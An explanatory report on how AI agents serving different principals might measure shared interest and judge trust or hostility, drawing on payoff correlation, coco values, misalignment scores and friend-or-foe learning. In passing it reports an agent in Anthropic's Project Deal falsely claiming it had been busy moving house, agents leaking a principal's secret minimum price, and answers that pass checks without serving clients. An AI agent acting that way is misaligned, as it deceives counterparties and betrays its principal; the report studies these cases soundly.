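# Trust and hostility among AI agents with partly diverging interests

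## Agents, principals and partly shared goals

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal, usually for a person or an organisation. Most agents still deal with one human at a time, but a growing number also meet agents that work for somebody else, in a shared codebase, a marketplace or a negotiation. The people behind two such agents rarely want exactly the same thing or exactly opposite things. A buyer and a seller, for example, both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. Game theorists, sociologists and computer scientists built formal models of trust, alliance and enmity for such situations long before language models existed. It is still unclear whether those models fit agents that learned their behaviour from data.

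### Agents and their principals

An older meaning of "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another, and *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) argues that current AI is bringing that meaning back. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its *principal*. In their work on the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define an AI agent as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals for a human principal.

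The agents in this report run on large language models (LLMs). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The harness, a layer of software around the model, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

A *learned agent* is one whose behaviour comes from training. The owner of a rule-based trading program can open the code and read the rule that makes it sell, but a language model contains no such line of code. Its developers can write down what they are aiming for, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) did for Anthropic's Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*. That document feeds into training and so shapes how the models behave, but it does not fully determine their behaviour. Reid and colleagues attribute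 much of the recent gain in agents' competence to training that rewards answers a program can verify, and an answer can pass the check without being what a client wanted.

An agent can also have several principals at once. Anthropic names three for Claude: itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. A shop's support agent thus answers to its developer, the shop and the customer, and the three may disagree about whether to give a refund. In a negotiation, "principal" usually means the party that sent the agent.

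Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how closely agents' goals matched those of the people they served in one modest task. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, which makes 45 pairs to compare. The agent's ranking ordered a pair the same way as its person's ranking 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Anthropic thought this surprisingly good for so short a chat, and attributed the market's shortfalls mostly to what the agents did not know about their people. An agent could bargain faultlessly and still pursue a goal that differed from its principal's preferences on roughly four pairs in ten.

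Ignorance is only one source of the gap. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an earlier market in employees' belongings, one agent excused a late reply by falsely claiming that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a human chatting online. Nobody had instructed it to do this, and the behavior presumably came from its training.

### From tool calls to peers

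One agent can use another like a search engine, sending a prompt and getting a result. Coding agents do this routinely when they split a job among worker agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently this way but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own and no clear hierarchy. The main worry with a worker agent is whether its answer is right, but a peer may also have a reason to withhold the right answer.

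So far, many encounters between agents of different principals are accidental. Reid and colleagues consulted people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The agents meet anyway through shared documents, calendars and codebases. These encounters sometimes go badly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents with incompatible instructions for the same codebase each mistook the others for saboteurs.

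Other meetings between agents are deliberate. In Project Deal, the agents of 69 employees haggled in ordinary language over more than 500 listed items and, with no human sign-off, closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Businesses can use protocols such as A2A, a common standard for messages between agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that have adopted it and lists PayPal's merchant services among its live uses. The paper objects that the standard lets agents of competing principals bargain but sets no rules for their strategic conduct. Consumers' assistants have also begun to meet, partly as a curiosity. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a New York dinner for 22 founders and investors, during which 14 of their agents talked in a chatroom. The organiser limited the conversation to 30 minutes and let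 the agents share only what their owners had cleared.

Whether anything enforces a promise between two agents depends on where they meet. Inside one organisation, somebody has authority over every agent. Where several organisations deploy agents under common rules, a contract or a platform's terms can partly replace that authority. On the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, there may be neither authority nor common rules. Reputation does not necessarily make up for this. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) observes that people can start and stop agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting name to protect. Its assurances are then what game theorists call cheap talk, words that take no effort to say and bind nobody. The paper also holds that an agent must put the interests of the person it acts for first, and so should cooperate only where both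 sides gain.

That rule conflicts with the default behavior of chat assistants, which is to help whoever is talking to them. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) add a third role to the usual pair of user and assistant: the counterparty, who converses with the agent and may want the opposite of what the principal wants. In their example, the principal is selling a used car and tells the agent to ask for $15,000, accept no less than $12,000, and keep that minimum secret. If the counterparty asks for the lowest acceptable price, an agent that tries to help whoever it is talking to will reveal the minimum, which is disloyal to the seller. Now suppose the buyer would pay up to $14,000. Any price strictly between $12,000 and $14,000 leaves both sides better off than no sale, so both want a sale, but their interests conflict over the price within that range.

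The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями* relayed a Financial Times report in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how advocates press a client's case while staying fair, and was studying how far its negotiating agents should trust other agents. One option it was considering was to give an agent a document, signed by its user, that sets out the agent's powers and limits. Anthropic declined to comment.

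### Trust, attitude, sentiment and shared interest

In ordinary speech, "I trust her" can mean that she is competent, that she is on my side or that I like her. It is useful to separate these meanings when discussing agents. *Trust* is an expectation that another agent will do a given thing, strong enough to rely on at some risk. *Attitude* is how an agent's conduct responds to another's interests, whether by helping, harming or ignoring them. *Sentiment* is the positive or negative tone or feeling that an agent expresses, towards another agent or in general. *Shared interest* is how similarly two parties rank the possible outcomes, regardless of what either feels or intends.

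Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "colluding" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human understanding or intent. "Attitude" and "sentiment" can be read the same way here, which requires no view on whether software has an inner life.

Suppose a furniture maker's agent must get a load to Rotterdam by Friday, and two other agents offer space on a lorry. The first works for a rival, which gains whenever the furniture maker loses a customer. Its messages are curt, but it has honoured all twenty of its earlier bookings because the contract imposes fines for lateness. The second works for a sister company, which loses money whenever the furniture maker does. It writes warmly and looks for ways to be useful, but it sent lorries to the wrong depot on three of its last five jobs. The load should go with the rival, even though the sister company's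 agent is the friend in interest, attitude and sentiment. Trust attaches to a particular task, so the rival's record with lorries does not make it a good source of advice on what to charge for a sofa.

In Project Deal, an agent's tone didn't always match how it bargained, though this misled nobody very badly. One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent greeted the seller of a folding bike as a ray of sunshine, then bargained her price down from $75 to $65. Across the experiment, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sale prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. This was a small market among colleagues, and results may differ in harsher settings.

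### Payoffs in two examples

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. The best-known table of payoffs is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents, working for different firms on a shared codebase, promise to review each other's changes. A careful review takes effort and benefits the other side. An agent cooperates if it reviews the changes carefully and defects if it approves them without reading them. Each cell of the table lists agent A's payoff first, then agent B's.

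| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in either case, and the same holds for B, so two agents that reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but their interests conflict because each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

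Repeated play gives agents more reason to cooperate, because an agent that defects in one round may be punished in a later one, and taking turns at exploiting each other averages only 2.5 a round. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. In a repeated version with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

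The table shows the agents' own payoffs, which may differ from their principals'. For example, training might lead A to give B's payoff the same weight as its own principal's, while the principals' payoffs stay as in the table. A would then value mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 2, and either outcome in which only one agent cooperates at 5. Cooperating would be better for A whatever B does (6 against 5 if B cooperates, 5 against 2 if B defects). If B always defects, A's principal gets 0 every round, because A's learned goals still favour cooperating.

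In the other example, three agents representing a buyer, a seller and a carrier are arranging a delivery of goods. The buyer needs the goods on its own schedule, the carrier needs a schedule that fills its lorries, and the seller earns the same on either schedule. The talks can also collapse over price or delivery.

| Outcome | Buyer's agent | Carrier's agent | Seller's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on the buyer's schedule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
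| Deal on the carrier's schedule | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| No deal: price talks fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No deal: delivery talks fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under either schedule, only one of the buyer's agent and the carrier's agent gains, while the other gets what it would have had with no deal. The seller's agent can gain together with either of them, so it is a natural partner to both, even though they are rivals over the schedule. Negotiations can fail in two ways, which give each agent the same payoff but leave different records of which talks broke down.

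*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines whether an agent bargaining in a supply chain creates value, transfers it to the counterparty, or destroys it through delay or by accepting terms worse than no deal. The table can represent most of these outcomes. Either deal creates a total of 8 points. Switching from the buyer's schedule to the carrier's transfers 4 points from the buyer to the carrier, and if the talks collapse, all 8 are lost. The paper adds that automated procurement repeats an agent's systematic errors, as well as its gains, across many contracts.

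Here, too, an agent can miss what its principal wants. A seller that hopes for repeat orders might value the buyer's schedule at 4 and the carrier's at 3, but not mention this preference when briefing its agent. The agent, indifferent between the two schedules, could side with the carrier and report a success.

Three questions follow. Should an agent represent another agent's interests, its attitude, its reliability at a task, or a single label such as friend or enemy? How should third parties affect that representation, for instance when the seller's agent vouches for the carrier's agent to the buyer's agent? Which of the formal models still hold when the agents they describe do not fully share their principals' goals?

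## Measuring how far two agents' interests agree

"Ally" and "adversary" can describe how two agents treat each other, or how their payoffs are related before either has done anything. In the delivery example, the buyer and the seller both gain from a deal even if their agents have never exchanged a message. Anyone who knows the payoffs can try to calculate how far two agents are allies in this second sense.

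### Payoff correlation

One simple way to measure how far two agents' interests agree is to check whether one agent's payoff tends to be high in the outcomes where the other's is high. Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, proposed measuring this with the correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the two payoffs always rise and fall together in proportion, and −1 in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* uses the same coefficient as an adjustable parameter to generate games anywhere between those extremes.

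$$r=\frac{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)(b_k-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)^2\;\sum_k (b_k-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here a and b are the two agents' payoffs in outcome k, and the bars mark their averages. In the delivery table, the buyer's payoffs over the four outcomes are 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1 and deviate from that average by 3, −1, −1 and −1. The seller's payoffs of 4, 4, 0 and 0 average 2 and deviate from it by 2, 2, −2 and −2. Multiplying the paired deviations and adding the products gives 6 − 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The squared deviations sum to 12 for the buyer and 16 for the seller, and 8 divided by the square root of 12 × 16 is 0.58. The result is also 0.58 for the seller and the carrier, and it is −0.33 for the buyer and the carrier.

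Two agents that each share interests with a third, like the buyer and the carrier, do not necessarily share interests with each other.

For a group, Zizzo averages the correlations of all the pairs, which gives 0.27 here. He also suggests a "self-centred" version that averages only the pairs a given agent belongs to, which gives 0.58 for the seller and 0.12 each for the buyer and the carrier. These figures would be more useful to an agent choosing its partners, since 0.27 doesn't describe any one agent's position.

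The correlation between players' payoffs helps predict how much people cooperate. *Game harmony as a predictor of cooperation in 2 x 2 games* reports an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma and several other games with two players and two actions each, in which simple harmony measures explained two-thirds or more of the variance in average cooperation. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, Zizzo and Tan broke down data from Oxford and Frankfurt an der Oder by experiment, country and learning history, and explained around half of the variance. Both results concern averages over groups of people, so they indicate which games tend to produce cooperation, but not whether a particular opponent will cooperate. Language models may also respond to payoffs differently from people.

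### Which outcomes to count

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two agents' payoffs have a correlation of about −0.69, although both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each agent's four payoffs average 2.25. The two outcomes in which the agents act alike add 2.12 to the numerator of the correlation, and the two in which one exploits the other subtract 12.38. The denominator is 14.75.

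Zizzo deliberately counts the one-sided outcomes. An index could instead use only the equilibrium, the outcome from which neither side gains by changing its action alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is mutual defection, where both get 1, so the index would miss the conflict over who exploits whom.

Counting every outcome equally is also an assumption. Two agents that have reviewed each other's code for months, and that respond to a careless review with one of their own, will rarely end up in a one-sided outcome. Suppose they act alike nine times in ten, cooperating as often as defecting. The correlation between their payoffs, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is then +0.19. If they always act alike, it is +1, even though the payoff table is the same.

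The delivery example also has this problem, though less obviously. If we merge the table's two rows for failed talks into a single "no deal" row, the correlation between buyer and carrier goes from −0.33 to −0.5, and the correlation between buyer and seller from 0.58 to 0.5. If a deal is certain and only the schedule is open, the correlation between buyer and carrier is −1, and the one between buyer and seller is undefined because the seller's payoff no longer varies.

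Correlation is also symmetric, so it can't show that one agent gains by helping the other while the other gains by harming it. Suppose agent A can run heavy jobs on a shared server, which gives A a point and takes one from B, while agent B can repair the shared tests, which gives each of them a point. If each does what is best for itself, B helps A and A hurts B. Each agent can act or not, and across the four combinations the correlation between their points is exactly 0, but B would be wrong to treat A as neutral.

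*How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes several other measures, which give different results for the prisoner's dilemma. One marks the outcome each player would choose in reply to each of the opponent's actions, then counts how many marked outcomes the players have in common. By this measure the players are 50% aligned, but the outcome they have in common is mutual defection, which is worse for both than mutual cooperation. Another measure compares how B's actions rank for B with how they rank for A. Since B gains by defecting and A gains if B cooperates, the players come out as maximally unaligned. A third rates B's actual choice on a scale from the worst B could have done for A to the best. With the same payoffs, an agent that cooperates gets 1 and an agent that defects gets 0, so this measures attitude. It doesn't show why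 B acted as it did, and an agent with conflicting instructions can score as low as a hostile one.

The result also depends on whose payoffs go into the calculation. If agent A gives both principals' payoffs equal weight, as in the earlier example, its goals have the same correlation, +0.39, with the payoffs of its own principal and those of B's principal. The correlation between the two principals' payoffs is still −0.69.

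An agent's goals can also differ widely from its principal's in practice. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, agents and people ranked 61% of pairs in the same order. Subtracting the 39% they ranked in the opposite order, a common measure of correlation between rankings, gives only 0.22. An agent that identifies allies by its own goals could therefore be right about who shares those goals but wrong about who shares its principal's interests.

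### Common interest and opposed interest

It is often more informative to separate what two sides want in common from what they are fighting over. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write a game as the sum of two simpler games. In the common part, both players get (A + B)/2, the average of their payoffs. In the opposed part, A gets (A − B)/2 and B gets the negative of that. Adding the parts gives back the original payoffs, and as *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) also notes, the split works for any two-player game. For the prisoner's dilemma it looks like this:

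| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Common part | Opposed part, for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only B defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Only A defects | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table also shows why the correlation is −0.69 even though the agents have a common interest. More is at stake in the opposed part, which ranges from −2.5 to 2.5, than in the common part, which ranges only from 1 to 3. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 2.25 for the common part and 12.5 for the opposed part. Because A's and B's payoffs vary equally, the correlation is the common sum minus the opposed sum, divided by their total, or −10.25/14.75.

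Kalai and Kalai use the split to calculate what each player should get. In the common part, the players act as one team and take the best outcome. In the opposed part, they compete, and each gets what it can guarantee itself against the other's best play. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the sum of its payoffs from the two parts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best common outcome gives each player 3. In the opposed part, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, which leaves both at 0. Each player's coco value is therefore 3 + 0 = 3, the same as its payoff from mutual cooperation.

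The opposed part matters more when one side is stronger. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and share the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns 3 dollars per customer and the second earns 1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn 300 and 100 dollars. The best joint plan sends the first vendor to the beach and the second to the airport, for a total of 680 dollars, or 340 each if split equally. The opposed part is worth 100 dollars to the first vendor, which is added to the first vendor's 340 and subtracted from the second's to give a coco value of 440 and 240. Since the vendors earn 600 and 80 under the plan, the first pays the second 160.

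Payments like this can let two agents both gain from cooperating even when their payoff correlation is −1, as in a game of pure conflict. In a game from Kalai and Kalai's longer *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), one player can either do nothing, which leaves both at zero, or give up 1 dollar so that the other gains 3. The correlation over these two outcomes is −1. But if the other player pays 2 dollars for the sacrifice, both end up 1 dollar ahead, which is also the coco value.

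Kalai and Kalai prove that this is the only solution that meets a short list of conditions, including that the players waste nothing and that having an extra option never lowers a player's value. The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the players can make binding agreements, can pay each other, and care only about expected money. Kalai and Kalai write mainly for an arbitrator seeking a fair and efficient settlement, and they don't claim to describe what players actually do. A marketplace that holds both parties' money might be able to enforce such a settlement.

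The assumption that payoffs share a common unit is especially hard to justify for learned agents. Doubling all of B's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma changes neither B's best choices nor the correlation, which ignores units. But the coco value becomes 4.5 for A and 5.5 for B, and the recommended plan is now for A to cooperate, B to defect and B to pay A 4.5. This makes sense for two firms that both count in dollars, because B would have twice as much at stake. If the numbers are instead scores that two separately trained agents attach to outcomes, there is no established way to convert one agent's scores into the other's.

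The coco value also covers only two players, since the competitive half of the calculation has no direct equivalent for three. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for any number of players that agrees with Kalai and Kalai's for two. A value for the buyer, seller and carrier together would need a similar formula.

### Allies on one matter, opponents on another

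The buyer and the seller have a correlation of 0.58 only because the delivery table leaves out the price of the goods. On the price they are opponents. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, built a model around this kind of difference. They define misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population hold incompatible goals in a given "problem area". Each pair of goals has a conflict value c between 0 (fully compatible) and 1 (mutually exclusive), and the score for the area is the average over all pairs of the n agents:

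$$M=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}$$

Suppose the three delivery agents have to settle a schedule and a price, and all of them want some deal. The seller has no goal about the schedule, and the carrier has none about the price of the goods. In the model, an agent with no goal about an issue doesn't conflict with any other agent over it.

| Pair | Schedule | Price of goods | Reaching a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
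| Buyer and seller | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Buyer and carrier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller and carrier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment of the group | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The buyer's opponent is the carrier in the first column and the seller in the second. Kierans and colleagues use the term "strange bedfellows" for agents that agree closely on one matter and conflict on others. A buyer's agent that labeled the seller only as an "ally" could sensibly ask for the seller's support on the schedule, but it might also tell the seller the highest price it would pay.

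The score also depends on who is in the group. If a second seller with no view on the schedule joins the talks, there are six pairs instead of three, and misalignment on the schedule falls from 0.33 to 0.17, even though nothing has changed between the buyer and the carrier. A platform operator may want the group's score, but an agent choosing a partner needs the score for its own pair.

Kierans and colleagues also let each agent give each area a weight from 0 to 1. For each area, they multiply a pair's conflict by the square root of the product of the two agents' weights, then average the results across areas to get an overall score. In their shopping example, the agents are a customer, a retailer that wants to sell household stock, and the retailer's recommender system, which has its own goal of maximising the value of each checkout. For household goods, the customer's conflict is 0.5 with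 the retailer but 0.9 with the recommender. Misalignment is 0.09 for food, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. The conflict values and weights are illustrative, not measurements of real customers.

Averaging over areas can hide high misalignment in the area that matters most. Another of their examples involves an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian, and covers eight areas, from collisions to stop signs. If the two have completely conflicting goals in every area, the formula gives a misalignment of 0.70 for collisions with pedestrians but only 0.21 overall, because the pedestrian cares little about most of the other areas.

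The model doesn't measure agreement between agents. The seller and the carrier score 0 on the schedule because the seller doesn't care about it, but two carriers that need the same schedule would also score 0. The model therefore can't distinguish an ally from a neutral party, which payoff correlation can do at least in simple cases. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model describes a single moment, treats conflict as symmetric and ignores differences in power. They also leave open how to learn an agent's goals and how to separate one problem area from another.

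### Learning when to cooperate

An agent is seldom told the other side's goals explicitly. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) studied whether agents could learn when cooperation was worth attempting. Most earlier research on teamwork with unfamiliar partners assumed that everyone shared one goal, so cooperating was always right. In their study, a partner could share all of the agent's goals (full overlap), some (partial overlap) or none (no overlap). A goal was worth pursuing if the agent wanted it and could either achieve it alone or find a partner who wanted it too.

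The researchers adapted two simple grid games. In the reaching game, two agents earned a reward by meeting in one of four corners, but each corner was worth 1 to some agents and 0 to others. A central square gave 0.2 to an agent that went there alone. Agents could not leave a square once they had chosen it, so heading for a corner had the higher expected reward only if the partner was more than 20% likely to come. In the foraging game, the agents collected apples, oranges and plums, and some pieces needed two agents to pick. Each agent also displayed a noisy signal of its goals.

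Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from reaching it. The agent first learns from recordings of simple scripted agents how to reach a goal, such as walking up to a fruit and picking it, which takes the same skill whoever the partner is. It then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) which goal to choose with a given partner. The researchers compared GRILL with PPO, a general reinforcement learning method, and with LIAM and OMG, which each add a model of the partner. They trained each method 20 times and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes of each kind of overlap.

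GRILL earned higher rewards than the other methods, by a wide margin in foraging. In the reaching game, all the methods did about equally well when goals overlapped. When no goals overlapped, they all did considerably worse because they kept going to corners where nobody would join them. PPO chose the right square less than 30% of the time. In foraging, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time whatever the overlap, but it passed up achievable joint goals slightly more often than the other methods did.

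Taylor-Davies and colleagues also tested a version of GRILL that learns to predict its partner's actions. In foraging, prediction raised rewards by 5.5% when the partner's signal was clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy, and 142.6% when there was no signal. In the reaching game, prediction made no discernible difference, perhaps because the partner's movements already reveal its goal.

The experiment used small, fully visible worlds with two agents, neither of them a language model. A partner with different goals pursued them independently, and no agent earned a reward for another's failure, so the experiment compared allies with neutral parties but included no adversaries. The signals were noisy but honest, whereas an agent in a negotiation may gain by falsely claiming to share a goal.

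## Telling a hostile agent from one with conflicting instructions

Misjudging a partner in the foraging game did little harm beyond some wasted effort, but the same mistake can do more damage in a shared codebase. If a file that one agent wrote disappears, another agent may have deleted it to do harm, because its own instructions conflicted with keeping it, or by accident. The right response depends on the reason. A saboteur should lose its access to the codebase. An agent with conflicting instructions has probably done what its principal asked, so the two principals need to talk.

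### Hostile, indifferent, neutral and unknown

An agent's attitude toward another is a response to the other's interests, so the surest way to identify it would be to change those interests and see what happens. Suppose agent A is rewriting a program in Rust, and agent B keeps replacing A's files with a Go version. B's behavior could look the same whether it is hostile or only following its instructions. Then A's principal changes her mind and asks for Go as well. If B was only following its instructions, it stops, because it no longer has a reason to replace A's files. If B was hostile, it starts spoiling the Go version too.

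An agent that merely has conflicting instructions is *indifferent* to A and would do the same work whether A gained or lost. Indifferent agents can still do a lot of harm. In the delivery example, the buyer's agent and the carrier's agent can each make the other lose 4 points without caring about the other's result. A *hostile* agent has A's loss as its goal and may even give up something of its own to cause it.

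The words "neutral" and "unknown" describe what an observer has learned. If agent C has had many chances to help or harm A and has done neither, A can record C as *neutral*. If A has never met agent D, D is *unknown*. Software that stores each attitude as a single number between −1 and 1 would probably give both a 0 and lose a useful distinction. If C and D each deleted a file, A's opinion of D should change much more than its opinion of C, because A has a long record of C doing no harm and no record of D.

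### Friend-or-foe learning

An early way to build attitudes into a learning agent was to assume them. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) starts from Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward it will collect if it takes each action in each situation. The agent corrects an estimate whenever it sees what follows. When a second agent is present, the reward depends on both agents' actions, so the learner needs a table entry for every pair of actions. To judge how good a situation is, it also has to assume something about what the other agent will do there.

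A friend, in this method, is an agent that will do whatever is best for the learner, and a foe is one that will do whatever is worst for it. If Q(s, a, b) is the learner's estimate for situation s when it takes action a and the other agent takes action b, the value V of the situation is

$$V_{\text{friend}}(s)=\max_{a,b} Q(s,a,b)\qquad V_{\text{foe}}(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{b}\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b)$$

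With a friend, the learner picks the best entry in the table and relies on the other agent to choose the matching action. With a foe, it chooses probabilities π for its own actions that maximize its expected payoff against the most harmful reply. It randomizes because a foe can exploit an agent that always does the same thing, as in rock-paper-scissors. Littman had already studied the foe case in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which covers exactly two agents with directly opposed goals.

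Assuming that the other agent is either a friend or a foe doesn't work well in the prisoner's dilemma. A learner that assumes a friend defects because its highest payoff, 5 points, comes from defecting while the other cooperates. A learner that assumes a foe expects the other to defect, and defects too because 1 point is better than 0. Two such learners get 1 point each, whichever assumption they make. A partner that cooperates as long as the other agent does has its own interests, so it is neither a friend nor a foe.

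*Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that friend-or-foe learning has stronger guarantees that its estimates will converge than an earlier method based on equilibria, but that someone must first label every other agent as friend or foe. A later method, M3DDPG, avoids the labelling by treating every other agent as an adversary. It shifts the other agents' actions in the direction that would hurt the learner most, then trains the learner against the result. This makes the learner more robust, but the same paper objects that it also treats real allies as enemies.

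*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, includes one in which the agent has to work out another party's attitude for itself. The agent enters a room and chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In one room a friend has placed the reward to help the agent, in another a foe has placed it to thwart the agent, and in a third the placement is random. The agent does best with a friend by sticking to one box, so that the friend knows where to put the reward, but with a foe it has to choose unpredictably. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018), ordinary Q-learners failed to reach the best result against an adversary that adapted to their choices, because they treated the reward as a fixed feature of the room. Learners with an explicit model of the adversary did reach it, but their designers had specified in advance that there was an adversary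 to model.

### Attitude as a response to strategy

Other agents can fall anywhere between perfect friend and perfect foe, and *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) represents this range as a scale. The paper treats whatever an agent faces, including other agents, as an "environment" that may have some knowledge of the agent's private strategy (the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions). A friendly environment uses this knowledge to raise the agent's payoff, an adversarial one uses it to lower the payoff, and an indifferent one doesn't use it.

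In their model, the agent starts from a habitual strategy Q(X) and moves to a new one, P(X). The environment likewise moves from Q(Z) to P(Z). U is the agent's payoff, and D measures how far a new strategy has moved from the old one. Both sides act on a single quantity:

$$J=\mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)]-\frac{1}{\alpha}D\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big)-\frac{1}{\beta}D\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)$$

The agent tries to make J as large as possible. The environment's attitude depends on β. If β is positive, the environment also maximises J, so it helps the agent, and if β is negative, it minimises J. The further β is from zero, the further the environment will depart from its habits to help or to harm, and at zero it doesn't react at all. The number α plays the same part for the agent and sets how well it can adapt. The environment's best reply multiplies the habitual probability of each of its actions z by a factor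 that depends on how good that action is for the agent:

$$P(z)\propto Q(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\beta\sum_x P(x)\,U(x,z)\Big)$$

Ortega and Legg's first experiment used a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two arms. In each round the machine put one reward behind one of the arms, and the agent got it by choosing that arm. By habit, the machine favoured the second arm 60% of the time. They tried four values of β and compared an agent that tossed a coin 1,000 times with one that pulled the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. The formula gives these expected average rewards:

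| Machine | β | Coin tosses | 500 pulls of each arm in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

In the column for coin tosses, the agent earns the same from every machine. Choosing at random gives an adversary nothing to exploit, but it also prevents the agent from learning anything about the machines' attitudes. To learn about them, an agent has to be predictable sometimes, preferably when little is at stake.

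The second experiment had four arms with different average payoffs, and the arm with the highest average was also the least variable. The agent mostly pulled that arm against an indifferent machine, mixed several arms against an adversarial one, and kept to a single arm with a friendly one. As the machine became friendlier, the agent's best choice moved to arms with lower average but more variable payoffs. In the model, the machine can shift a variable payoff more easily, so a friendly machine can help more on those arms. An agent that wrongly assumes the machine is indifferent would therefore miss out on help as well as fail to anticipate harm.

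In the third experiment, the agent drew a line to sort 25 points into two classes, and the environment chose the correct labels. A slightly adversarial environment (β = −0.1) moved members of one class towards the agent's line. A more adversarial one (β = −1) flipped nearly all the labels. When Ortega and Legg let the agent adapt, it did significantly better by randomising its line a little. With a friendly environment, the two converged on a sharp line that matched nearly all the labels.

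All of this assumes a single encounter with a known β. To estimate β from a record, Ortega and Legg suggest testing how well each of a range of possible values predicts the environment's past actions, given the agent's strategy at the time. They also propose a simpler check for whether the environment reacts at all. An environment that can see only the agent's actions should respond to those actions alone, so if its replies also vary with the agent's private strategy, it must have some other source of knowledge about that strategy. Both methods need extra assumptions, such as that the environment's attitude stays the same while the agent collects evidence.

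Like the measure that rated B's choice by its effect on A, the model doesn't show why another agent acts as it does, because the environment's only possible goal is to raise or lower the first agent's payoff. A negative β would describe the agent that keeps replacing Rust files very well, even though that agent only wants the program to be in Go. To judge whether B is hostile, A has to explicitly consider that B may have different instructions.

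### The case of the missing file

Suppose an agent finds that one of its files has vanished after another agent worked in the same directory. The first agent can use Bayes' rule to compare three explanations, giving each a prior probability and an estimate of how likely a deletion would be if that explanation were true. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a deletion | Product | Probability after |
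|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 13% |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.0600 | 77% |
| Accident | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.0078 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.0778, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. Hostility is now more than six times as likely as before, but at 13% it is still much less likely than conflicting instructions.

An agent that never thinks of conflicting instructions has only two products to compare, 0.0100 and 0.0078, so it concludes that hostility is about 56% likely. It has seen the same evidence and made no arithmetic error, but it has divided the probability that belongs to conflicting instructions between the two remaining explanations, with most of it going to hostility.

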